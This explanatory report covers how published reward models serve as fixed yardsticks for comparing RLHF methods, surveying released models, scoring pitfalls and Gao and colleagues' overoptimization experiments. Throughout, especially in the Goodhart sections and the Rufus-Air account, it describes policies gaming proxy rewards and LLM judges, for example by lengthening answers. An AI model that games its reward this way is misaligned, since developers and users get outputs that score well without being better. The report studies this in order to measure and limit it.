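# Public reward models as fixed yardsticks for comparing RLHF methods

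## What a reward model is and how it can serve as a yardstick

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human preference judgements and then use it to train other models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some groups publish the weights of their reward models. Researchers can then freeze a published model and compare training methods by the scores it gives to each method's outputs. A model used this way is a reference reward model, and it can serve as a yardstick because different studies can use the same one.

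Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how often this goes wrong, because success is hard to define formally and learning systems exploit loopholes in the reward as written. People find it much easier to react to a system's output than to define success, so RLHF collects their reactions and fits a reward function to them.

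### The three steps of RLHF

The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The recipe starts with a pretrained language model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good responses to prompts (about 13,000 in the training set) and the developers train the model to imitate those responses. From here on, researchers usually call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt.

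In the second step, people compare responses. Xiong, Dong and Yang give a typical example in a post on how to train reward models. A man wants his girlfriend to cook more. The assistant has asked whether he reminds her how nice the food tastes, and he admits he could do it more. One candidate reply says that might work and adds that he could tell her how much he appreciates the effort. The other reads, "Have you considered making an effort to create more harmonious interactions?" The label marks the first reply as better. A prompt, two responses and a label make up a preference pair, and a reward model learns from many thousands of these pairs. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by having each labeler rank four to nine responses at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

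The third step is policy optimization. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to produce responses that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. The reward model already replaces the labelers at this stage, so nobody reads the responses.

### From preferences to scores

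Labelers say which response is better, and the reward model has to output a number. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To build the network, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single value, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Training then minimizes, averaged over all the pairs,

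loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network gives the fuller reply about cooking a score of 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the fuller reply is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The loss on this pair is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the labeler had chosen the vague reply, the loss would have been −log 0.18, about 1.70, and training would have pushed the scores much harder, toward the opposite order.

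Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability and loss as any other pair 1.5 apart. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it has no fixed relation to a 2.0 from another reward model. For this reason, researchers pick a zero point after training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also compares only responses to the same prompt, so it does not establish whether a score on a cooking question is comparable with a score on a tax question. Comparing two methods on the same prompts avoids this problem, because any offset the reward model adds for a particular prompt cancels when we subtract one method's score from the other's.

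### Ways of optimizing against a score

A policy that chases the reward without restraint can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), of how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started from. To compute it, one samples responses from the trained policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its old one, and averages. The policy then maximizes

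average reward − β × KL divergence

with β setting how tightly the penalty holds. KL divergence also serves as a rough gauge of how much optimization has taken place, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against comparing different algorithms by it, because they found that reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-n sampling does.

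Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. It draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts this bound at about 4.5 nats for n = 256.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. For each batch, it computes the ratio of the new to the old probability of what the policy wrote. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, PPO stops pushing it further, which makes large changes in a single update unlikely.

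DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss above, with r(y), the score of a response y, replaced by β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability the policy now gives to that response and π₀(y) is the probability it gave at the start. The policy thus acts as its own reward model, and Lambert's derivation shows that DPO has the same penalized objective as the reinforcement learning route. A separate reward model can still be used to label the pairs that DPO trains on.

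### Three jobs for one published model

Kaufmann and colleagues list being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation as one benefit of splitting RLHF into a reward model and a policy. The reward model can also be reused in another project, separately from the policy. Developers and researchers use published reward models in three different ways, and it is easy to lose track of which one a given paper is discussing.

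The most obvious use of a public reward model is to supply the training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes its reward from the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and uses no reward model built in-house or trained on new human labels. It takes prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference data, but does not train on that set's human labels, so all of the policy's reward at this stage comes from the Skywork model.

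A reward model can also label preference data in place of people. Someone generates two responses per prompt, scores both with the model, and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen. The results have been uneven. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data cheaply, used a Skywork model as its annotator in early experiments, but the fine-tuned models got significantly worse, so it used a general language model instead. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that preference labels from an older Skywork model led to strong gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test general instruction following, and notable losses on IFEval and FollowBench, which check whether a response obeys explicit constraints. That paper promotes a rival method, but it also reports that the Skywork labels beat this method on AlpacaEval by a large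 margin.

The remaining use of a reward model is to score finished models, and most of what follows is about this use. It dates back to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a fair baseline for their comparisons, a GPT-3 with a well-written introductory prompt, so two of them spent an hour each writing candidate prompts. They chose the prompt that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a validation set.

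Some experiments combine the jobs on purpose. Wang and colleagues average the scores of two public Skywork-Reward-V2 models and define that average as true quality for the experiment. A stand-in for human judges like this is called a gold reward model. They use its scores to label the better response in each training pair, train smaller reward models on those labels, and train policies against the smaller models. They then score the results with the gold model. The smaller models are called proxy reward models because they approximate the gold model roughly as an ordinary reward model approximates human judgment.

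When a policy is trained against a reward model, a high score from that same model shows little more than that the optimizer worked. A high score is stronger evidence that the policy is good when it comes from a held-out scorer, one not used for labeling, training or tuning. For this reason, Wang and colleagues add judges from an unrelated model family.

### Why researchers want a fixed yardstick

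The first reason to use a reward model in place of human raters is cost. Gao and colleagues say they used a gold reward model because human labels are expensive. The differences they wanted to detect were small, so each needed many labels, and fitting a curve required many such measurements. The numbers have grown since then. For the best-of-n part of their study, Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from each of three policies, or 768,000 responses in total. A reward model can score that many on a few machines, but no academic group could pay people to read them.

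Reward models are also more repeatable than human labelers. The labelers that Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a second panel, or the same panel a month later, would return somewhat different results. A frozen reward model gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. These scores can still be consistently wrong, for example if the model overrates flattery.

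Comparing results across papers is the benefit that requires the reward model to be public. If two groups each report that their method wins, but they used different labelers, readers can't compare the two results directly. A shared reward model would make this possible in principle, but the groups would also need to use the same prompts, starting policy, sampling settings and zero point, and publishing the model's weights fixes none of these.

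### Benchmarks and LLM judges

Two other instruments sit close to the reference reward model, and their names do not help to keep them apart.

A reward-model benchmark is a set of labelled comparisons for testing reward models; RewardBench is the best known. In the usual format, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes it, each item holds a chosen and a rejected response, and accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model scores the chosen one higher. The benchmark is a dataset for grading reward models, whereas a reference reward model is a network that grades responses or the policies that wrote them. Benchmark scores can inform the choice of a reference reward model, but a good score does not guarantee that the model will do well in a given job. For example, the Skywork model that produced poor training labels for *ActiveUltraFeedback* had scored higher on *RewardBench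 2* (2025), a later and harder benchmark, than the language model that replaced it.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to say which response is better. In a widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces, the judge receives a question and two answers and must give a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie. Researchers usually report the outcome as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's response is preferred to a fixed baseline's. People also call these judges generative reward models, which causes much of the confusion between the two. A reward model, as this report uses the term, scores each response alone, without instructions, and its training on preference pairs has fixed what it rewards. An LLM judge's verdict depends on the wording of the prompt and can depend on which answer comes first, so Wang and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders.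 If the judge is a commercial service, the company behind it can also change or withdraw the model, which makes it unsuitable as a fixed yardstick.

In the Wang experiment, the two LLM judges agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of 444 calibration pairs, while the two gold reward models agreed with each other on 91.4%. The two reward models may agree this often partly because they belong to the same release.

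### How a yardstick can fail

Gao and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." With reward models, this takes the form of overoptimization, in which a developer optimizes a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore treats overoptimization as an extreme form of the law. In milder cases, quality stops improving while the proxy's score keeps rising.

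One way a reference reward model can go wrong is by misjudging responses, so that its scores differ from what people would say about them. Some of this error is unavoidable because people also disagree with one another. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time, only slightly less often than the labelers agreed among themselves. Scattered errors do limited harm to a comparison of methods because they average out over many prompts, but consistent errors do not. If the reward model overrates long answers, every method that lengthens answers will score higher than it should.

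A reward model can also fail as a yardstick because methods have been fitted to it. Training directly against it is the most obvious way this happens and the easiest to rule out. It can also happen without such training, when a researcher tries twenty settings of a method, scores each with the reference model and publishes the best. This amounts to best-of-n sampling over methods instead of responses, and later papers that build on the published winner repeat the selection. Selecting by a reward model's score does not always lead to bad results. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final fine-tuned models that way and found that the longer training it favoured also improved human ratings, but they had those ratings to check against. Misjudgement by the reward model can be found by having people and the model rate the same fixed set of responses. Fitting requires different evidence, because agreement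 on that set only applies to similar responses, and a method that has since adapted to the yardstick will produce different ones.

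## Which reward models have been released and used as references

Research groups have published reward models since 2020, usually so that others could check an experiment or train their own policies. Few groups proposed their model as a yardstick, but some models became references when researchers later needed one and picked from what was available.

The table lists the main reward models released for text. "B" stands for billion parameters, and the base model is the language model that the developers turned into a reward model.

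| Year | Release | Publisher | Size and base model | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Summarization models | OpenAI | 1.3B, GPT-3 style | 64,832 human comparisons of summaries |
| 2023 | trlX models | CarperAI and partners | Up to 20B; the most accurate is GPT-J 6B | OpenAI's comparisons; the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF |
| 2023 | AlpacaFarm | Stanford | 7B, LLaMA | Comparisons on 10,000 instructions, in simulated and human versions |
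| 2023 | UltraRM-13B | OpenBMB | 13B, Llama 2 | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings) and public human data |
| 2023 | Beaver reward and cost models | Peking University | 7B, LLaMA | PKU-SafeRLHF, with separate labels for helpfulness and harm |
| 2024 | Pythia checkpoints | Hugging Face, Mila and others | 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, Pythia | OpenAI's comparisons |
| 2024 | ArmoRM | RLHFlow | 8B, Llama 3 | Public datasets with ratings of separate qualities |
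| 2024 | Skywork-Reward v0.1 and v0.2 | Skywork | 8B, Llama 3.1; 27B, Gemma 2 | About 80,000 pairs from public datasets |
| 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork | 0.6B to 8B, Qwen3 and Llama 3 | About 26 million pairs, curated by people and language models |

### OpenAI's summarization models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) came out two years before InstructGPT and applied the same approach to one narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers call the task TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put on their own summaries. The team started with a model it had fine-tuned on human-written summaries, then trained it as a reward model on about 80 contractors' choices between pairs of summaries.

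*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* used models of 1.3B and 6.7B parameters, and OpenAI released the 1.3B ones. The code's README lists the supervised baseline, the reward model and the policy trained by reinforcement learning, so outsiders could run every stage of a finished experiment. OpenAI also released a model card and the comparison data.

OpenAI did not offer this reward model as a standard for other people's work. Stiennon and colleagues released the dataset "for further research". In its account of the project, OpenAI called the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences" because it had been trained on few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries.

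Only the dataset from the release became a benchmark. By 2024, TL;DR was one of the most popular tests for RLHF methods, and the two replications described next both trained new reward models on OpenAI's comparisons. Outdated software may be one reason they did not reuse the original model. OpenAI has archived the code, expects no updates, and supports only Python 3.7 on Ubuntu 18.04, so anyone who wants to score outputs with the original model has to recreate an old environment.

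### trlX and the Pythia checkpoints

trlX is an open-source library for RLHF on models of 70B parameters and more. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, tested it by repeating two well-known experiments, OpenAI's summarization work and Anthropic's training of a helpful assistant. They then released the supervised, reward and reinforcement-learning models at every scale, again "for further research". CarperAI, the lab behind the library, was just as plain about its aim in Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a write-up of the summarization half: it wanted to recreate OpenAI's results.

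For the assistant experiment, the team trained reward models from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. The best was a 6B model built on GPT-J, which picked the preferred answer in 72% of test pairs. The team used it to provide the reward for policies of all sizes. To evaluate the trained policies, they used human annotators rather than the reward model. The annotators chose between each policy and a supervised baseline of the same size.

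Havrilla and colleagues also found some evidence against relying too much on the reward model. One of their methods, ILQL, learns offline from a fixed set of labelled responses, and those labels can come from a reward model or directly from the human choices. Labels of +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one worked better than the reward model's scores. They think this is because the reward model sometimes scores the rejected response higher, which adds noise.

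Around the same time, some people argued for such releases on other grounds. *On the importance of open sourcing reward models*, a post written soon after ChatGPT appeared, argued that public reward models would make alignment cheaper for everyone, let many more people study how reward functions fail, and let the public see whose values the models carry. One commenter objected that people would over-optimize against anything public. Another suggested keeping one reward function open for training, which is the role the releases in the table correspond to, and a different one hidden for testing.

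Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, returned to the TL;DR summarization task because small, undocumented implementation details had made OpenAI's pipeline hard to reproduce. The task suits careful replication because summaries are short and bad ones are fairly easy to spot. They trained supervised, reward and PPO models at three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with four random seeds each, and published the checkpoints and code to support further research.

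Their 2.8B and 6.9B policies outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B checkpoint on win rate against human-written summaries, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The comparison used OpenAI's policy as a baseline and did not use a reward model for scoring. The result doesn't show that the newer pipeline is better at equal size, because both policies have more than twice as many parameters as OpenAI's and start from a different base model.

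The three Pythia reward models are not interchangeable either. Huang and colleagues compared their preferences with GPT-3.5's on the same pairs. The 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time, but the 1B model agreed only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. Someone who chose the smallest model to save money could get rankings that reverse GPT-3.5's.

### AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm has the best claim to having been released as a benchmark. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator in which commercial language models stand in for human labelers, so that researchers can try out methods cheaply before paying for real feedback. Its stated goal "is not to train a good model with simulated data" but to analyze methods. Stanford CRFM's announcement, also titled *AlpacaFarm* (2023), describes the accompanying implementations of PPO, best-of-n sampling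 and other algorithms as resources for others to use.

The 7B reward model had a smaller role in this design than its later use might suggest. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, sampled pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, collected preferences on those pairs, and trained a reward model on those preferences. Several of the reference methods optimize this reward model, including best-of-n sampling, PPO, and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n picks. Because these methods share a reward, differences between them come from how they optimize it.

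In the final comparison, thirteen simulated annotators, made from several language models and prompts, compare each policy's output with that of OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 instructions to produce a win rate. Dubois and colleagues checked the resulting rankings against human ones. They did not use the reward model to score the finished policies, but researchers studying overoptimization later gave it that role, using it as a gold reward model.

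### UltraRM, Beaver, ArmoRM and Skywork

The reward models of 2020 to early 2023 were each built for a particular experiment. The next ones were intended for wider use, mostly in training, which also made them convenient for scoring.

OpenBMB, an open-source group with ties to Tsinghua University, released UltraRM-13B together with UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts and responses rated by GPT-4. Much of UltraRM's training signal about quality therefore comes from a language model rather than from people. OpenBMB meant it for open developers to use in training and best-of-n sampling, and experimenters then adopted it as a gold reward model. It has less documentation than that use requires. On the model's page, RSchaefferAtGoogle asked for the code behind it in a post titled *Code to create this reward model?*

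Peking University's Beaver models come in pairs, with a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. The team wanted to train assistants to be helpful while keeping harm below a limit. Unlike the other models in the table, the cost model has a meaningful zero. Its labelers marked each response as safe or unsafe as well as comparing responses, and an extra term in the loss pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. A cost of 2.0 therefore means that the model classifies the response as unsafe, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward can't be interpreted on its own. This makes the pair useful for comparing safety methods, because researchers can report average helpfulness and the share of responses with positive cost. The Peking team released the models as parts of a training method, though it also trained a separate "unified" pair for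 its own evaluations.

ArmoRM, from the research group RLHFlow, is designed to make a reward model's single score easier to interpret. The network first predicts ratings for 19 qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and a second, small network uses the prompt to set the weight of each rating. RLHFlow presented it as a better and more transparent reward model. In one of its best-known uses, the developers of SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, ranked responses with ArmoRM to create their training pairs.

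Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry design and focused on choosing data. Version 0.1 came out in September 2024, and version 0.2 followed within weeks, after the developers removed training pairs that overlapped with a benchmark. Version 2, released in 2025, used far more data and included eight models in six sizes. All of them are general-purpose reward models that their developers advertised by their benchmark scores. They became yardsticks because researchers used them that way. For example, Wang and colleagues averaged two V2 models to produce a gold reward.

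Which reward models are used as references appears to depend a lot on popularity. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 27 models and picked five to study closely, based partly on benchmark standing and partly on adoption. The two most-downloaded dedicated reward models in their pool, over the 30 days to late July 2026, were ArmoRM and the 8B Skywork v0.2. Both were about two years old by then, and newer Skywork models had been out for a year. Download counts don't show whether users were training, labelling or evaluating, but they suggest that people keep using a familiar model after a better one appears. This is partly an advantage for a yardstick, because old results remain comparable.

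### What a release must fix

Besides naming the model, a release has to specify the following so that two laboratories can get the same score for the same response and judge how much to trust it.

- The weights and their revision. Publishing a training recipe is not enough. When Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8B reward model with four seeds, accuracy hardly moved (66.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points), but the average reward on the validation data was 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4. The four copies ranked summaries about equally well and disagreed about the numbers. A paper should also give the exact revision, because the owner of a model page can replace the files under the same name.
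- The prompt template. The TL;DR models expect the subreddit, the title, the post and then "TL;DR:", with no space after the colon and one space before the summary. Chat models expect special markers around each turn. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* explains, the template that adds these markers sits in the configuration of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a release without that file leaves users guessing.
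- Truncation. The TL;DR pipeline limits a post to 512 tokens, and it removes whole paragraphs instead of cutting mid-sentence. Huang and colleagues show a post of 519 tokens that shrinks to 449. A laboratory that simply cut off the last seven tokens would show the reward model a noticeably different post.
- Numerical precision. Some differences are harmless. Adding the padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, on the left instead of the right changed the 6.9B model's average score by about 0.0005. Rounding can be larger. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 its values lie 0.125 apart, and two responses of slightly different quality can tie.
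- Score normalization. Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoid comparing score margins across models because each model sets its own scale. Even with one model, the zero point can differ, as the next example shows.
- The licence. Meta did not allow others to pass on the original LLaMA weights, so Stanford released its reward model as a set of differences, in Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-farm-reward-model-sim-wdiff*. Users had to get LLaMA from Meta and add the two together. The files include a small one called model_sum.txt, apparently a checksum for the result.
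- The training data. A second laboratory can compute the same score without it, but can't check whether the test prompts were in the training set. Counts alone do not settle this. For OpenAI's public comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues give 64,832 in total, Havrilla and colleagues give 92,534 for the training part, and Huang and colleagues give 92,858.

Replications of OpenAI's work differ in how they normalize scores. OpenAI shifted all scores by one constant so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Huang and colleagues did the same. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a replication built on CarperAI's library, instead subtracts from each score the score of the human-written summary of the same post.

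Huang and colleagues print a post from a man who wants to lose his feelings for a friend. Their 6.9B reward model gives the PPO policy's summary 2.87, the supervised model's −3.42 and the human-written one −1.66. OpenAI's convention leaves these scores as they are, while the other subtracts the human-written summary's score, giving 4.53 for PPO and −1.76 for the supervised model. The gap between the two policies is 6.29 either way, so a paper that runs both methods itself can use either convention. A reader who compares scores from two papers that use different conventions will get the wrong gap.

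A mistake about where the response ends does more damage because it doesn't shift every score equally. A reward model of this kind produces a number at every token, but training adjusts only the one at the end marker, the special token that closes a response. For one summary that ends "leave me alone?", Huang and colleagues report −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker, so the correct score is 0.65.

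Now suppose a second laboratory uses the same weights and the same summary but lets the end marker double as the padding token, a common shortcut. The scoring code finds the first padding token and reads the number one place before it. Here that token is the end marker, so the code reads the question mark's number and reports 0.24. If a length limit had also cut off the question mark, the reported score would be −1.83. The smaller error, 0.41, is about a quarter of the standard deviation of this reward model's scores, which is enough to matter when two methods have similar scores.

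Policies that never learned to stop cause a related problem. Their responses reach the length limit without an end marker, so the reward model has no valid score for them. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI replaced such scores with −1. A laboratory that instead uses the score at the last token will rate the same policy differently, by an amount that depends on how often the policy fails to stop.

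CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr_rm_checkpoint* is the trlX reward model for summaries. Its page holds only an 11.8 GB weights file and a small settings file for the version-control system, with no README, tokenizer, configuration or licence. The file size fits about six billion parameters at two bytes each, so one can guess the base model and the precision. CarperAI's code and write-up provide more details, but two careful teams could still reconstruct the missing parts differently.

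### Practice in 2026

By 2026, at least in open recipes, the reward model has a smaller share of training than it had in InstructGPT. One example is *Rufus-Air*, which researchers at Amazon described in September 2026 and which documents every stage. The team starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106B parameters, 12B of them active per token. They then apply supervised fine-tuning and seven stages of reinforcement learning, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to supply the reward only in the last stage.

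Most of the earlier stages use more reliable checks. In the reasoning and coding stages, programs check the policy's work, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. The general tool-use stage checks rule-based assertions, and the coding-agent stage again runs tests. Instruction following is an exception because an LLM judge grades it against a rubric. The team still put it early because the policy was already close to the desired behaviour and had little room to game the judge.

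The team ordered the stages by how easily a policy can exploit each reward. Later stages update the same parameters as earlier ones, so the team wanted the most exploitable reward to act for the shortest time. The Skywork model was left to score the quality of open-ended answers, which no program can judge. The team had noticed that responses had grown longer without becoming more useful, and that no earlier stage checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. It chose a public reward model to keep the stage reproducible.

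Even for this job, the reward model worked only on some prompts. The team tried three public preference datasets as prompt sources. On HelpSteer3, whose instructions are broader and more complex, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts about instruction following and tool use were unsuitable because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response met complicated constraints. The team settled on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that passed a validity filter, which are comparatively short, everyday conversations.

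The reward model's arbitrary zero point affects which long responses are penalized, because the team added a length penalty that lowers a long response's reward only when the raw reward is positive. Without this penalty, adding a constant to all the rewards would normally change nothing, since the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. The published responses in HH-RLHF average −4.23 for the chosen and −8.41 for the rejected, while those in another of the datasets average 17.06 and 12.08. If a reward model ranked every response identically but scored each one ten points higher, the same recipe would penalize many more long responses.

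The team used Arena-Hard v2 for the final evaluation rather than relying on the Skywork score, which it had just trained against. In Arena-Hard v2, Claude Sonnet 4 judges responses against those of an older GPT-4. The last stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. On creative writing, the finished model still trailed the 60.3% reached by GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model.

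*Rufus-Air* presents one recipe and criticizes most developers for reporting theirs in too little detail to reproduce. Checkable answers have also changed when researchers need a reference reward model. If two methods aim to improve mathematics or code, researchers can compare them by counting correct answers and passed tests, without a reward model to stand in for a human judge. They still need a reward model or an LLM judge for advice, explanation, conversation and creative writing, where people disagree most about what is good.

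## Using a released reward model in place of human judges

When a gold reward model replaces human judges, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, researchers can quickly compute a "true" score for every response. They can then measure, at as many points in training as they need, how far the policy's proxy score diverges from its "true" score as the policy is optimized against the proxy.

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, using a gold model that OpenAI has not released. Other groups have since used it with public models.

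### The experiment step by step

1. Take a policy after supervised fine-tuning and have it write two responses to each of many prompts.
2. Score both responses with the gold model and mark the higher-scoring one as better.
3. Train a proxy reward model on these preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Optimize the policy against the proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold model plays no part here.
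5. At regular intervals, score the policy's responses to test prompts with both models.
6. Plot both average scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

In a typical plot, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first, then flattens and falls. The developer should have stopped at the peak of the gold curve, and the gap between the curves is how much the proxy overstates the policy's progress. In ordinary RLHF, people supply the labels in step 2, and few teams can afford to repeat step 5 with people, so developers mostly see only the proxy curve.

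Best-of-n sampling suits the experiment because its KL divergence can be calculated from n alone, using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Ten samples give 1.4 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, while Wang and colleagues treat it as an upper limit, which is safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why with a toy model whose policy chooses among a few fixed outputs. The output that the proxy ranks highest therefore has some probability from the start. If that probability is one in ten, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however large n is.

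Researchers can use one large batch of N responses per prompt to estimate how best-of-n performs for every n up to N. They sort the batch by proxy score and calculate each response's chance of having the highest proxy score in a random subset of n responses. For the response with the i-th lowest score, this probability is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For N = 4 and n = 2, the four probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Multiplying each response's gold score by its probability and adding the results gives the expected gold score for that n.

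### Gao's two formulas

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts and GPT-3 models throughout. Their gold model was the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them for doing barely better than chance. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team kept a tenth of them for validation.

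After the runs, the team shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They then looked for a simple formula for the gold score R. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they settled on

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. The team fitted both numbers separately for the two methods. They do not expect the reinforcement learning formula to hold near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

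The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
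| About 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Six samples give more than 60% of the possible gain. The curve is quite flat around its peak, so going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 lowers the gold score by only 0.09. The score would not return to zero until about 200 billion samples.

With a curve this flat, data up to a thousand samples gives little information about the decline, so a formula fitted to such data could easily be wrong at larger n. Gao and colleagues tested this by choosing the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then running the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They checked that a fit to the early part of a run extended to the rest, but they had already seen such data when they chose the formula.

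These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts behave erratically. One prompt asks, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12M proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole higher than "A sponge", even though most people would call the sponge the right answer.

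Gao and colleagues also varied the size of each component and found that larger proxies gave higher gold scores. The coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size, though for reinforcement learning the same α fit every proxy and only β changed. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped more than making four passes over the same small dataset, which gave no improvement.

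The coefficients varied less regularly with the number of labels than with proxy size, which leaves open how large a KL budget a developer should allow for a given number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses this question.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6B policy started out better than the 1.2B one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The team tried only these two sizes.

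### Why the gold score lags and then falls

A simple statistical effect explains part of the gap. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. Selecting the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier classification of Goodhart's law. If both the gold score and the noise follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected gold score of a response is

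proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. A response with a proxy score of 2.0 then has an expected gold score of 1.6, and one with a proxy score of 4.0 has 3.2.

Under this model, the gold score lags behind the proxy but always rises with it, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimization moves the policy to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. The team links this effect to β and the noise effect to the difference between α and the slope of the proxy's curve.

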